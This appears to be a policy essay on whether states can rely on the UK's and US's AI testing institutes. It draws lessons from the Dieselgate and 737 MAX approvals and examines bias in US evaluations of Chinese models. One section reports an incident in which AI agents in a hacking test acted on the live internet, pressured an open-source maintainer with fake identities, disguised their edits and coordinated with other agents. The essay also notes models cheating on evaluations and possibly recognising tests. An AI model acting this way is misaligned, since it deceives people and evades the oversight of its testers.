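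Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported that Britain was meanwhile preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation. It was about to argue for rules on American technology while relying on American permission to test it. The US centre has instructions to resist such rules when it considers them unnecessary. Nobody has shown that the administration made access conditional on British restraint, but a government in that position has reason to choose its words carefully. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, AISI said that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. This may simply reflect the fact that it has never had the power to do so.

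### Relying on AISI means relying on Washington

A state that relies on Britain's AISI will get a warning about a dangerous American model only if the developer offers AISI the model, the US government allows it, and AISI finds the danger and reports it. If there were a 10% chance that the US government would keep the model from AISI until it was too late, the 64% chance of a warning in the earlier example would fall to about 58%. The true probabilities are unknown, but the need for US permission can only lower the chance of a warning.

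Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. That removes one source of bias. But if American agencies always test first, the developer may fix the worst problems before AISI sees the model. This is good for safety, but it means AISI cannot check what the Americans found, so a clean result from AISI is little evidence of whether the American testing was good. Countries that work closely with AISI inherit this dependence. Australia's institute agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with AISI, and Germany issued a joint statement with Britain on AI safety in June.

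A blocked test is less damaging than a lenient one in that it doesn't give false reassurance. A ministry can be more cautious when a test is missing, but only if it notices the gap. AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access to Anthropic's model, while press reports revealed the White House's role.

On 28 September, four days after the Politico story, AISI published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI published this adverse finding about a leading American developer at a time when it needed American goodwill, which is better evidence of candour than findings that developers quietly fixed before a release. However, AISI had presumably gained access to Astra before the request, so it could still publish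 even though it could not do new testing.

American officials cannot easily stop AISI from studying open-weight models. In late October it published work on whether filtering the training data of open biological models makes them safer, and on whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. It can also use the public versions of closed models like any other customer, and its testing software is free for other institutes to use. All of this remains useful to states that rely on AISI. In September, however, AISI lost early warning about the newest closed models and the chance to test them without their safeguards.

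### AISI's own pause

For part of that time AISI had itself stopped its most dangerous hacking tests. On the morning of 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent in a hacking exercise had been trying to plant malicious code in a real open-source project.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also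 left messages for other agents working on the same task, and later agents reused its accounts. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

AISI had given the agents open internet access and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and no system monitored the runs in real time, so the activity went on from 25 to 28 July before general security monitoring caught it. AISI then shut down all the runs within an hour. It admitted it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

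One warning came in April, when an agent inside one of AISI's test environments worked out the institute's name and identified one of its staff. Another came a week before the discovery, when AISI reported that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. A state that relies on AISI can reasonably judge it less competent because of this failure, which also put outsiders at risk, since the people who maintain open-source software may live in any country.

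AISI was more candid afterwards. It published the numbers and its own mistakes, told GitHub, which hosted the project, and planned an outside review by METR. It could hardly have kept the whole affair quiet, since the agent had posted in public and strangers had seen its code, but few of them could have known that a British government test was behind it. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), thought that a better prompt might have prevented this particular deception but that no wording would prevent every one. He praised the institute for "doing great work".

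In response to the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It then tightened its control of internet access, added monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and began checking that each task has a permitted solution. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations. That was about nine weeks after it discovered the incident, so its own mistake delayed its most dangerous cyber tests for longer than the White House's 17-day request did. American officials did not cite the incident when explaining the request, but anyone deciding in September whether to give AISI a new model with its safeguards off would have had reason to ask about it.

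## Do regulators go easier on their own country's manufacturers?

States relied on one another's regulators long before anyone tested AI models. Most of the EU relied on a few national authorities to approve Volkswagen's diesel cars, and most of the world relied on the US regulator to approve the Boeing 737 MAX. In both cases the home regulator approved a product with a serious hidden fault, and outsiders exposed the fault or acted on it first. Favouritism could explain these failures, but so could the regulators' heavy reliance on the manufacturers' own work, which they did little to check.

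### How one approval covered the EU

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, it needs a type-approval, a certificate that the model meets the safety and environmental rules. It applies to one member state's authority, and the other states must accept the result. Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the UK approved Volkswagen Group's cars, according to Wired-Gov's *Car emissions*, and the other 24 of the EU's then 28 members relied on those approvals. They could not easily stop doing so, because only the authority that issued a certificate could effectively withdraw it, as the European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) notes.

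The authorities did little of the testing themselves. They appointed technical services to carry out or supervise the tests, and the carmaker usually chose one and paid it. Many tests took place in the carmaker's own laboratory. Carmakers partly owned some technical services and bought advice on emission tests from others. The inquiry heard that a technical service might lose business if it ran extra tests on its own initiative.

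The standard emissions test was also easy to cheat because cars ran on rollers through a fixed 20-minute sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars gave off up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as US rules allowed. Volkswagen admitted that 11 million vehicles had this software, known as a defeat device, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s response to the “dieselgate” scandal* (2019).

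EU law banned defeat devices, but before September 2015 no national authority looked for one or asked carmakers to explain how their software controlled emissions. Germany's motor authority, the KBA, and its counterparts relied on the standard laboratory test, although the law allowed other tests. The KBA's representative told the inquiry that the rules were too vague to implement, but did not personally know of the KBA ever raising the problem. That account comes from *German type approval authority Kraftfahrtbundesamt leaves many questions open*, published by Greens/EFA, a party group in the Parliament.

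Officials had warnings. In April 2012 the European Commission's research centre reported that a diesel car met emission limits only between 20 and 30 °C. A Commission official replied by e-mail that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating". The heads of that official's department later said nobody had told them, and nobody followed up the report.

### How the cheating came out

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired West Virginia University's emissions centre, CAFEE, to test three diesel cars in the spring of 2013. The ICCT wanted to show European legislators that diesels sold in the United States could meet strict limits, according to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), but the tests led to Volkswagen being caught cheating on emissions.

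The team fitted the cars with portable equipment and drove them around California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxide, and the other 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Two of the three cars were also tested in the laboratory of California's air regulator, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. This let the regulators compare the same cars on rollers and on the road.

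The university submitted its report in May 2014, and Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. American regulators kept pressing the company to justify how its engines controlled emissions. They were suspicious partly because the cars polluted more when a test started with a warm engine than with a cold one. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen engineers admitted to the Californian regulator that they had used a defeat device. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused the company 15 days later.

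American regulators had also approved these cars, so a foreign regulator can miss a fault too. But they followed up once they had evidence, and their system gave them more independence. The European Parliament found that the EPA passes the fees it collects from manufacturers to the Treasury, and Congress sets the agency's budget. The EPA also borrows cars from private owners to test them. The European Court of Auditors notes that American regulators repeat about 15% of manufacturers' approval tests.

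### Was Germany protecting Volkswagen?

Favouritism towards domestic carmakers does not easily explain why Luxembourg's authority, which had no big carmaker to protect, approved Volkswagen cars and also missed the defeat device. National authorities competed for carmakers' applications, and a carmaker could choose an authority that charged low fees or interpreted the rules flexibly. A small state that earns fees from approvals therefore has a reason to be lenient to foreign firms.

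The inquiry also found that many governments were lenient toward the car industry in general. Italy, Spain, France, Slovakia, Romania and Hungary delayed a vote on road testing. These six and five others, including the UK, opposed the Commission's stricter proposal for nitrogen oxide limits in the new test. Germany is not in either group. Some governments took different positions in public than in committee.

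The evidence of favouritism is better for the period after the scandal broke, when nobody could claim not to know about the problem. The Commission accused Germany and the UK of refusing to hand over all the technical data from their investigations. In 2017 the newspaper Bild reported that the KBA had changed its report on the Porsche Macan after Porsche, part of Volkswagen Group, intervened. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Federal Motor Transport Authority sugarcoated investigation reports* (2017), the draft referred to a "defeat device, according to regulation", while the final version described "a modification of the emissions performance". Germany's transport ministry said such technical exchanges with manufacturers were standard.

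The KBA also approved Volkswagen's repairs. In September 2025 an appeal court in Schleswig-Holstein ruled that the KBA should not have approved a software update for one Golf model, according to dpa-AFX's *OVG* (2025). The update had a "thermal window", which reduces the emissions controls outside a certain temperature range. Volkswagen said the ruling was not final and that it would turn to Germany's constitutional court, according to AFP's *Volkswagen to take Dieselgate case to U.S. federal court* (2025).

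However, the KBA found that Volkswagen had broken the law, and Germany ordered an EU-wide recall of 8.5 million vehicles, according to AJOT's *Germany, U.K., Risk EU Court Fight in Wake of Volkswagen Scandal*. The Parliament's inquiry nevertheless described recalls as voluntary. Chancellor Angela Merkel denied that the government had failed to police the company, according to Gardner Web's *Merkel Denies German Government Role in VW Diesel Scandal*.

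The Fiat Chrysler case is a more direct test because two authorities judged the same cars. Germany's KBA alleged that some of them had an illegal defeat device, but the Italian authorities, which had approved the cars, disagreed. The European Commission later opened proceedings against Italy for failing to address the concerns. The case is consistent with regulators favoring their own country's manufacturers, but the Italian authorities were also defending their earlier approval. A regulator may defend a product it has approved to protect its own reputation, wherever the manufacturer comes from.

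A lenient approval can also make it harder to hold a manufacturer responsible later. A Bavarian appeal ruling published by Gesetze Bayern (2025) held that a carmaker was not at fault for its mistaken but unavoidable belief that its device was legal, because the approval authority had treated the practice as unproblematic for years.

### What the EU changed in 2018

Since September 2020, a new EU type-approval regulation has given outsiders more power to check a home authority's work. According to the European Parliament's *Approval and market surveillance of motor vehicles and their trailers*, the Commission can test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules. It can also suspend or withdraw approvals, so a country that accepts another's approval no longer depends entirely on the authority that issued it. Officials from other member states may review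 an authority's procedures, unless all its technical services are accredited to international standards.

Some of the new duties are light. Each state must test one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered, with a minimum of five, and only a fifth of the tests must cover emissions. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the Netherlands might have to test the emissions of only three cars a year. The Commission can fine a manufacturer only if no member state has already done so. The Commission's research centre, however, planned to test 40 to 50 models a year, at least as many as the EPA averaged between 2009 and 2013.

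Separate rules added a test on public roads, which seems to have reduced emissions. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car had passed it while emitting no more than 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Earlier cars had averaged about 450 or 800 on the road, depending on the generation. However, 168 was still more than twice the laboratory limit of 80.

National authorities still issue the approvals. The campaign group Transport & Environment wanted an independent agency to oversee the authorities, so that public health would come before the interests of "national car champions" (*Dieselgate inquiry backs establishment of EU testing regulator*), but the regulation did not create one.

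### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push its nose down automatically. DW reported that investigators suspected MCAS had reacted to false readings from a single sensor in each of two crashes, which killed 346 people in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019.

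US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the government, including a manufacturer's own employees. Boeing had about 1,500 people in the unit that did this work. The FAA office supervising them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 60 people in the Boeing unit. These figures come from *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR). The FAA set up this panel after the second 737 MAX crash, and its members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

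The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, which set out how the company would show that the aircraft met the rules. It delegated more as the work went on, including the safety documents related to MCAS, which it had at first kept for itself. The panel believed that Boeing would probably have made the design safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS.

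The FAA's lack of involvement mattered because MCAS changed during development. Boeing first designed it for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds during flight tests without updating the safety assessment. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. They scattered its description across several documents, which made it hard to see what MCAS did or how much authority it had. The draft pilot manual also no longer included information about MCAS, so the FAA board that assessed training needs did not fully understand the system.

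Boeing employees doing the FAA's work had to try to solve problems within the company before involving FAA experts. They could contact the FAA directly about some technical questions, but had to send their own unit a summary of the conversation. The panel found signs of "undue pressure" on these employees. It stressed that most aviation authorities delegate work and that delegation does not in itself make aircraft unsafe. The problem was that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently.

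### What foreign authorities accepted

Aviation authorities usually validate one another's certificates instead of repeating all the work, and concentrate on unusual features, which depends on someone identifying those features. Foreign authorities that relied on the FAA therefore also relied on Boeing's view that MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, was nothing new.

According to JATR, Europe's aviation agency recommended that Boeing's analysis of single and multiple failures be part of the certification evidence, but Boeing kept it as an internal document. Seeing the analysis might not have helped regulators, since Boeing had not updated it after adding MCAS.

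After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, foreign authorities grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. China and Indonesia acted on 11 March, and Singapore, Australia, the UK and the EU followed on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it saw no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the aircraft on 13 March, and the United States followed later that day.

The delay looks like home bias, although the FAA said it was waiting for data and cited new evidence when it changed its mind. Some of the authorities that acted first also had conflicts of interest. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and developing a competing airliner, and the EU is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival. They may have found it easier to ground an American aircraft, but their caution was justified.

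Foreign authorities no longer simply followed the FAA when it cleared the redesigned 737 Max in November 2020. Brazil cleared it within days, but Canada and the EU waited until January 2021, after their own reviews and test flights. Both let pilots silence a false stall warning using a method the FAA had not adopted. China waited until December 2021. In 2019, AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* had called the panel's findings a blow to the FAA's "long-established primacy" among regulators.

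### What the numbers can show

Scandals are a poor guide to how often regulators favour home firms, because investigators study the approvals that went wrong, while home products that regulators quietly turned away attract no attention. Counting refusals by nationality would also reveal little about EU car approval, where formal refusals were very rare because carmakers withdrew applications they expected to be refused.

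A better study would compare how home and foreign authorities judged the same products. This is easier with credit ratings, because several agencies grade the same borrower. The Fiat Chrysler dispute allows such a comparison, but only for one case.

European governments retested many diesel cars after 2015. In France's programme, only 4 of 52 vehicles met their emissions limits outside the laboratory. The Dutch authority found abnormal behaviour in 16 of the 30 vehicles it investigated, and a possible illegal defeat device in one, a Volkswagen. When manufacturers said their software protected the engine, authorities mostly did not conclude that the manufacturers had broken the law. They treated the evidence as conclusive only against Volkswagen. This suggests leniency towards the industry as a whole more than towards home firms, though a breakdown by nationality would be needed to tell.

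Recall figures are harder to interpret. By September 2018, the Commission's records listed about 11.3 million vehicles for recall in the EU over nitrogen oxide emissions. Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW accounted for 83% of them. Their large share does not show that Germany was strict, since Volkswagen had admitted cheating and sold a great many diesels.

The US and European responses differed most in their penalties. In the United States, Volkswagen agreed to a $1.45 billion civil penalty and a $2.8 billion criminal fine, together roughly $7,200 for each of the approximately 590,000 affected cars there. By February 2019, no EU member state had imposed any penalty under the type-approval rules. Volkswagen did pay €1 billion to the German state of Lower Saxony under other laws, but Lower Saxony owns about a fifth of the company's voting shares, so it bore part of that payment as a shareholder.

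The gap may exist partly because US regulators were harsh on a foreign firm, as well as because European regulators were lenient. But US regulators had also pursued American companies over defeat devices, including General Motors in 1995. American law was tougher, and some EU states had no system of penalties. One company's treatment under two very different legal systems cannot show how much of the gap is due to nationality.

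### Which problems can a foreign reader see?

A foreign government reading a test report needs to know why the report might be wrong, because the remedy depends on the reason. More money could help an understaffed regulator, but it would not remove a regulator's bias.

Reliance on the manufacturer's data should be the easiest problem to spot, because a report can state who ran each test, where, and on whose equipment. A reader who learned that a carmaker had hosted the test and paid the tester would know to be careful. But in the case of the 737 MAX, foreign authorities would have learned from a list of delegated tasks that Boeing was checking much of its own work, but not that MCAS had changed since the safety assessment.

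Outsiders can tell that a regulator is short of staff if it publishes its budget and the number of its engineers, but it is harder for them to judge how experienced those engineers are. Even the international panel could not establish how many of the FAA office's engineers were new to the job.

A regulator's duty to promote an industry is usually written into a law or mandate, but removing it does not guarantee strict oversight. Congress largely removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, more than 20 years before the FAA approved the 737 MAX. Leaders can also promote an industry without any written duty. Merkel acknowledged telling Californian officials in 2010 that German diesels were unlikely to meet tougher standards due in 2014.

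Favouritism is the hardest of these problems to detect, because a biased report can look like an honest one. Someone who read only the final report on the Porsche would have seen a dry technical phrase, and would not have known that the KBA had softened it from an earlier draft. Without drafts, a state that relies on a foreign regulator needs a second test by someone else, or enough of the regulator's reports on home and foreign products to reveal a pattern.

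### How AI testing differs

Government AI institutes depend less on the developer's test results than the FAA did. AISI runs its own evaluations, so an AI company cannot supply the results itself, as a carmaker's laboratory could. But the company provides the model and usually decides when AISI can start testing. A tester with little time may rely on the developer's account of what the model can do, as the FAA relied on Boeing's account of MCAS.

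AI evaluators also lack agreed limits like the ones car regulators have. A regulator would struggle to play down a car that emits 15 times the legal maximum. AI reports usually describe a model's abilities without measuring them against a legal limit, so an evaluator can be lenient in how it words its findings even when every number is correct.

Independent checks are also harder for AI models than for cars. The university researchers could get ordinary diesel cars and test them with equipment that costs around €80,000, by the European Court of Auditors' estimate. Outsiders can test the public version of an AI model in a similar way, but they cannot buy a closed model with its safeguards switched off.

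AI models could also behave differently under test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect a known test, but a model might learn during training to recognise an evaluation, without anyone programming it to and without its developer knowing. Experts told the European Parliament that car software was too complex for inspectors to search systematically for defeat devices, and the inner workings of a frontier model are even harder to read. The experts thought varying the test conditions was more likely to expose a problem, and AI testers can do that too.

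Governments may also find it harder to act on a late warning about AI than on one about aircraft. China and the EU could ban the 737 MAX from their airspace within a day or two of losing trust in it. A government can ban the sale of a dangerous AI model, but it cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded, or stop someone abroad from using the model to attack its computers.

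## Do government AI evaluations already favour the home country's models?

Between September 2025 and July 2026 the US testing centre, then called CAISI, published at least five evaluations of Chinese AI models, one of them jointly with Britain's AISI. Each found that the best American models were ahead. Outsiders have tested some of the same models, so home bias is easier to check for here than in car or aircraft approvals. CAISI's measurements agree fairly well with the outsiders' results. It favours American firms more clearly in its choices about which models to report on, what to compare them with and how to announce the results.

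### The first DeepSeek report

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some public and others that CAISI had built privately with universities and federal agencies. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best. One American model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

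The differences in security were larger. AI agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those based on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, though the rates were fairly low. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, V3.1 repeated them in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones in one dataset, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

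Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but American AI is also foreign to most governments.

Hartford (2025), in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called CAISI's report a political hit piece. Hartford, who makes AI models with few restrictions, objected that outsiders cannot reproduce results from private benchmarks and that CAISI tested for Chinese bias but not American bias. Hartford also accused CAISI of confusing DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with its downloadable models, which need not send data anywhere. The essay also criticises CAISI for leaving out open Western models such as Llama and Mistral, which might have been just as easy to misuse. This objection is only partly fair, because CAISI did test gpt-oss, an open American model.

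The scores for gpt-oss show how much the result depends on which models are compared. When CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in late 2025, it listed the earlier models' scores on eight benchmarks. GPT-5 beat DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight, but V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six and lost only on the two hacking benchmarks. A Chinese ministry could have used the same scores to announce that DeepSeek had overtaken OpenAI's open model.

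### How CAISI scores a model

CAISI (2026) tested a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then estimated a single ability score for each model, using a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

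p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance of success. The odds, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). If two models try the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds by ten.

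OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400)). Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

The same ratio can look large or small depending on the task. If V4 has a 10% chance of solving a task, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 61% chance. If V4 has a 97% chance, GPT-5.5 has 99.8%. Easy benchmarks therefore hide differences that hard ones reveal, as CAISI's results illustrate:

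| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
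| Three mathematics benchmarks, averaged | 98% | 94% | 96% |

V4 averages 91% on the five science and mathematics benchmarks, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 89%, but on the first three benchmarks in the table it averages 41% to Opus 4.6's 56%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while on CAISI's it looked comparable to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

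CAISI built two of the three benchmarks on which V4 did worst, including PortBench, and the ARC Prize Foundation built the third, ARC-AGI-2. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, about as much as on PortBench. This makes it less likely that V4 did badly because CAISI's benchmarks suit American models. It is more likely that the tasks are harder and that developers have had less chance to train on the PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 questions, which are not public.

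The method has other weaknesses. CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight, so abstract reasoning, with one benchmark in the table, counts as much as mathematics, with three. It also estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the tasks. And a single number may not fully capture ability. Opus 4.6 has a higher overall score than V4, at 999 points, but V4 was ahead on four of the nine benchmarks, though chance may explain some of those leads, none of which exceeded five points.

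CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which would have stopped it from dropping those on which DeepSeek did well. Foreign readers could check this if CAISI published each list before testing. Even then, an evaluator could choose benchmarks on which it expects its own country's models to do well.

### A British check on an American test

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, a public benchmark that measures how far a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. It was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

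Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had placed the model's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench the model scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability. According to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, as CAISI had found. On the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. If CAISI had exaggerated the American lead, it should have found a larger gap than AISI did, but its gap was the same or smaller.

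This is good evidence against a large bias in CAISI's measurements, but it covers only one model and one field. The two institutes also aren't fully independent. They work together, and CAISI runs its agents with Inspect, AISI's testing software, so they could share errors. AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underestimates open models, because it did not look for ways to improve their performance.

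CAISI took steps to test GLM-5.2 fairly. It used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics benchmarks and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI could have made the model look worse by leaving the prompt out, and few readers would have noticed. It also ran the Chinese models on its own servers and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that it had set up the models correctly.

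Some of its results favoured Chinese models. V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2.

### Safeguards off, then on

CAISI's treatment of safeguards makes the American models look both more capable and more resistant to misuse. When it measured capabilities, it switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. It left those safeguards on when it measured resistance to misuse. It ran the Chinese models without added filters in both cases.

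Each choice is reasonable on its own. Filters would hide some of an American model's ability, and someone who downloads a Chinese model can run it without filters. But the report shows the American models without filters in one chapter and with all their protections in another, a combination that ordinary customers cannot buy.

CAISI did not test the Chinese developers' own online services, and it warns that results there could differ, especially for security and safeguards. Its comparison is therefore more useful to a ministry worried about criminals downloading GLM-5.2 than to one choosing between an American and a Chinese online service.

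### Unnamed American models

In their joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" but did not name those models. According to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench and the American models averaged 76.2%. The American models could run code of their choice on the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 could not do so in any.

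Earlier that month, CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 had named the American models it used for comparison. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 41%, Opus 4.8 38% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%. Compared with GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 would have been about 9 points behind instead of 44. The comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2's score rose from 21% to 24% between the two reports. Still, a foreign government needs to know whether its own companies, or its enemies, could use the unnamed models.

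This test also carries AISI's name, so the decision not to name the models may not have been made by the Americans alone. The institutes also disclosed that they based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, and that this made the estimate less certain.

A university with enough computing power, in any country, could repeat much of CAISI's work on the Chinese open-weight models, but not its tests of closed American models with their safeguards off.

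### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI's eight months can be compared with independent estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. On the same index, it found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026.

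*How far behind are open models* analyses 17 public and private benchmarks. For each score, it counts the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. The gap is 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, perhaps because developers train on material that resembles the public tests. The results for Chinese open models alone have been much the same since mid-2024.

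In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analyst writing as scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the US frontier on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but about five months behind based on a preliminary score on Epoch AI's index. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems.

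| Estimate | Models and tests | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 |
| DeepSeek's own figures | DeepSeek V4 Pro, benchmarks it chose | about 2 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
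| Epoch AI | Open models since January 2026 | 4 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

AISI measured only hacking, so the difference between its estimate of four to seven months and CAISI's estimate of eight is not evidence of bias. CAISI's estimate is double Epoch AI's recent average, but at the low end of the range for private benchmarks. Neither comparison is exact, because CAISI used both public and private benchmarks.

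The private benchmarks may also exaggerate the gap. Some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose errors can make a model perform worse. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, one of these benchmarks, and that access may have inflated its scores. Outsiders disagree so much that CAISI could overstate the American lead by a month or two without anyone being able to tell.

Any estimate also goes out of date quickly. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that Moonshot's newer model had reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days, though it still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on another index.

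### Choosing what to test and announce

Even if all its numbers are right, CAISI gives foreign readers a lopsided picture, because it publishes detailed accounts of how Chinese models fail and little about how American models fail. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. The recent evaluations on NIST's list of the centre's updates are of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4. American models appear in them mainly as points of comparison, and CAISI publishes much less about its pre-release tests of those models.

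CAISI's test for Chinese Communist Party narratives is a clear case of selective comparison. CAISI built the test because no standard one existed, according to *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (Tom's Hardware). CAISI did not report a matching test for claims that favour the US government. A state that wanted to know whether a foreign model would mislead its citizens would need both tests.

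CAISI publishes some results by language, which helps readers judge how serious the problem is for them. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. A government in Latin America might reasonably worry less about this than one whose citizens use the model in Chinese.

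News coverage can exaggerate a slanted announcement. CAISI found that one American model, GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best, but Tom's Hardware reported that American models in general cost about 35% less to operate. CAISI's later announcement about DeepSeek V4 was more restrained. It contained no statement from the commerce secretary and listed V4's lower cost among the key findings.

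A state that ignored CAISI because of its slant would lose information that Chinese developers do not provide. Z.ai published no benchmark results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Moonshot published results from 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, but scaling01 points out that none covered hacking, biology, chemistry or other safety risks. If a Chinese institute tested the same American and Chinese models, its results would be a better check on CAISI than the developers' own figures, since any national bias would probably favour Chinese models.

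### What AISI finds in American models

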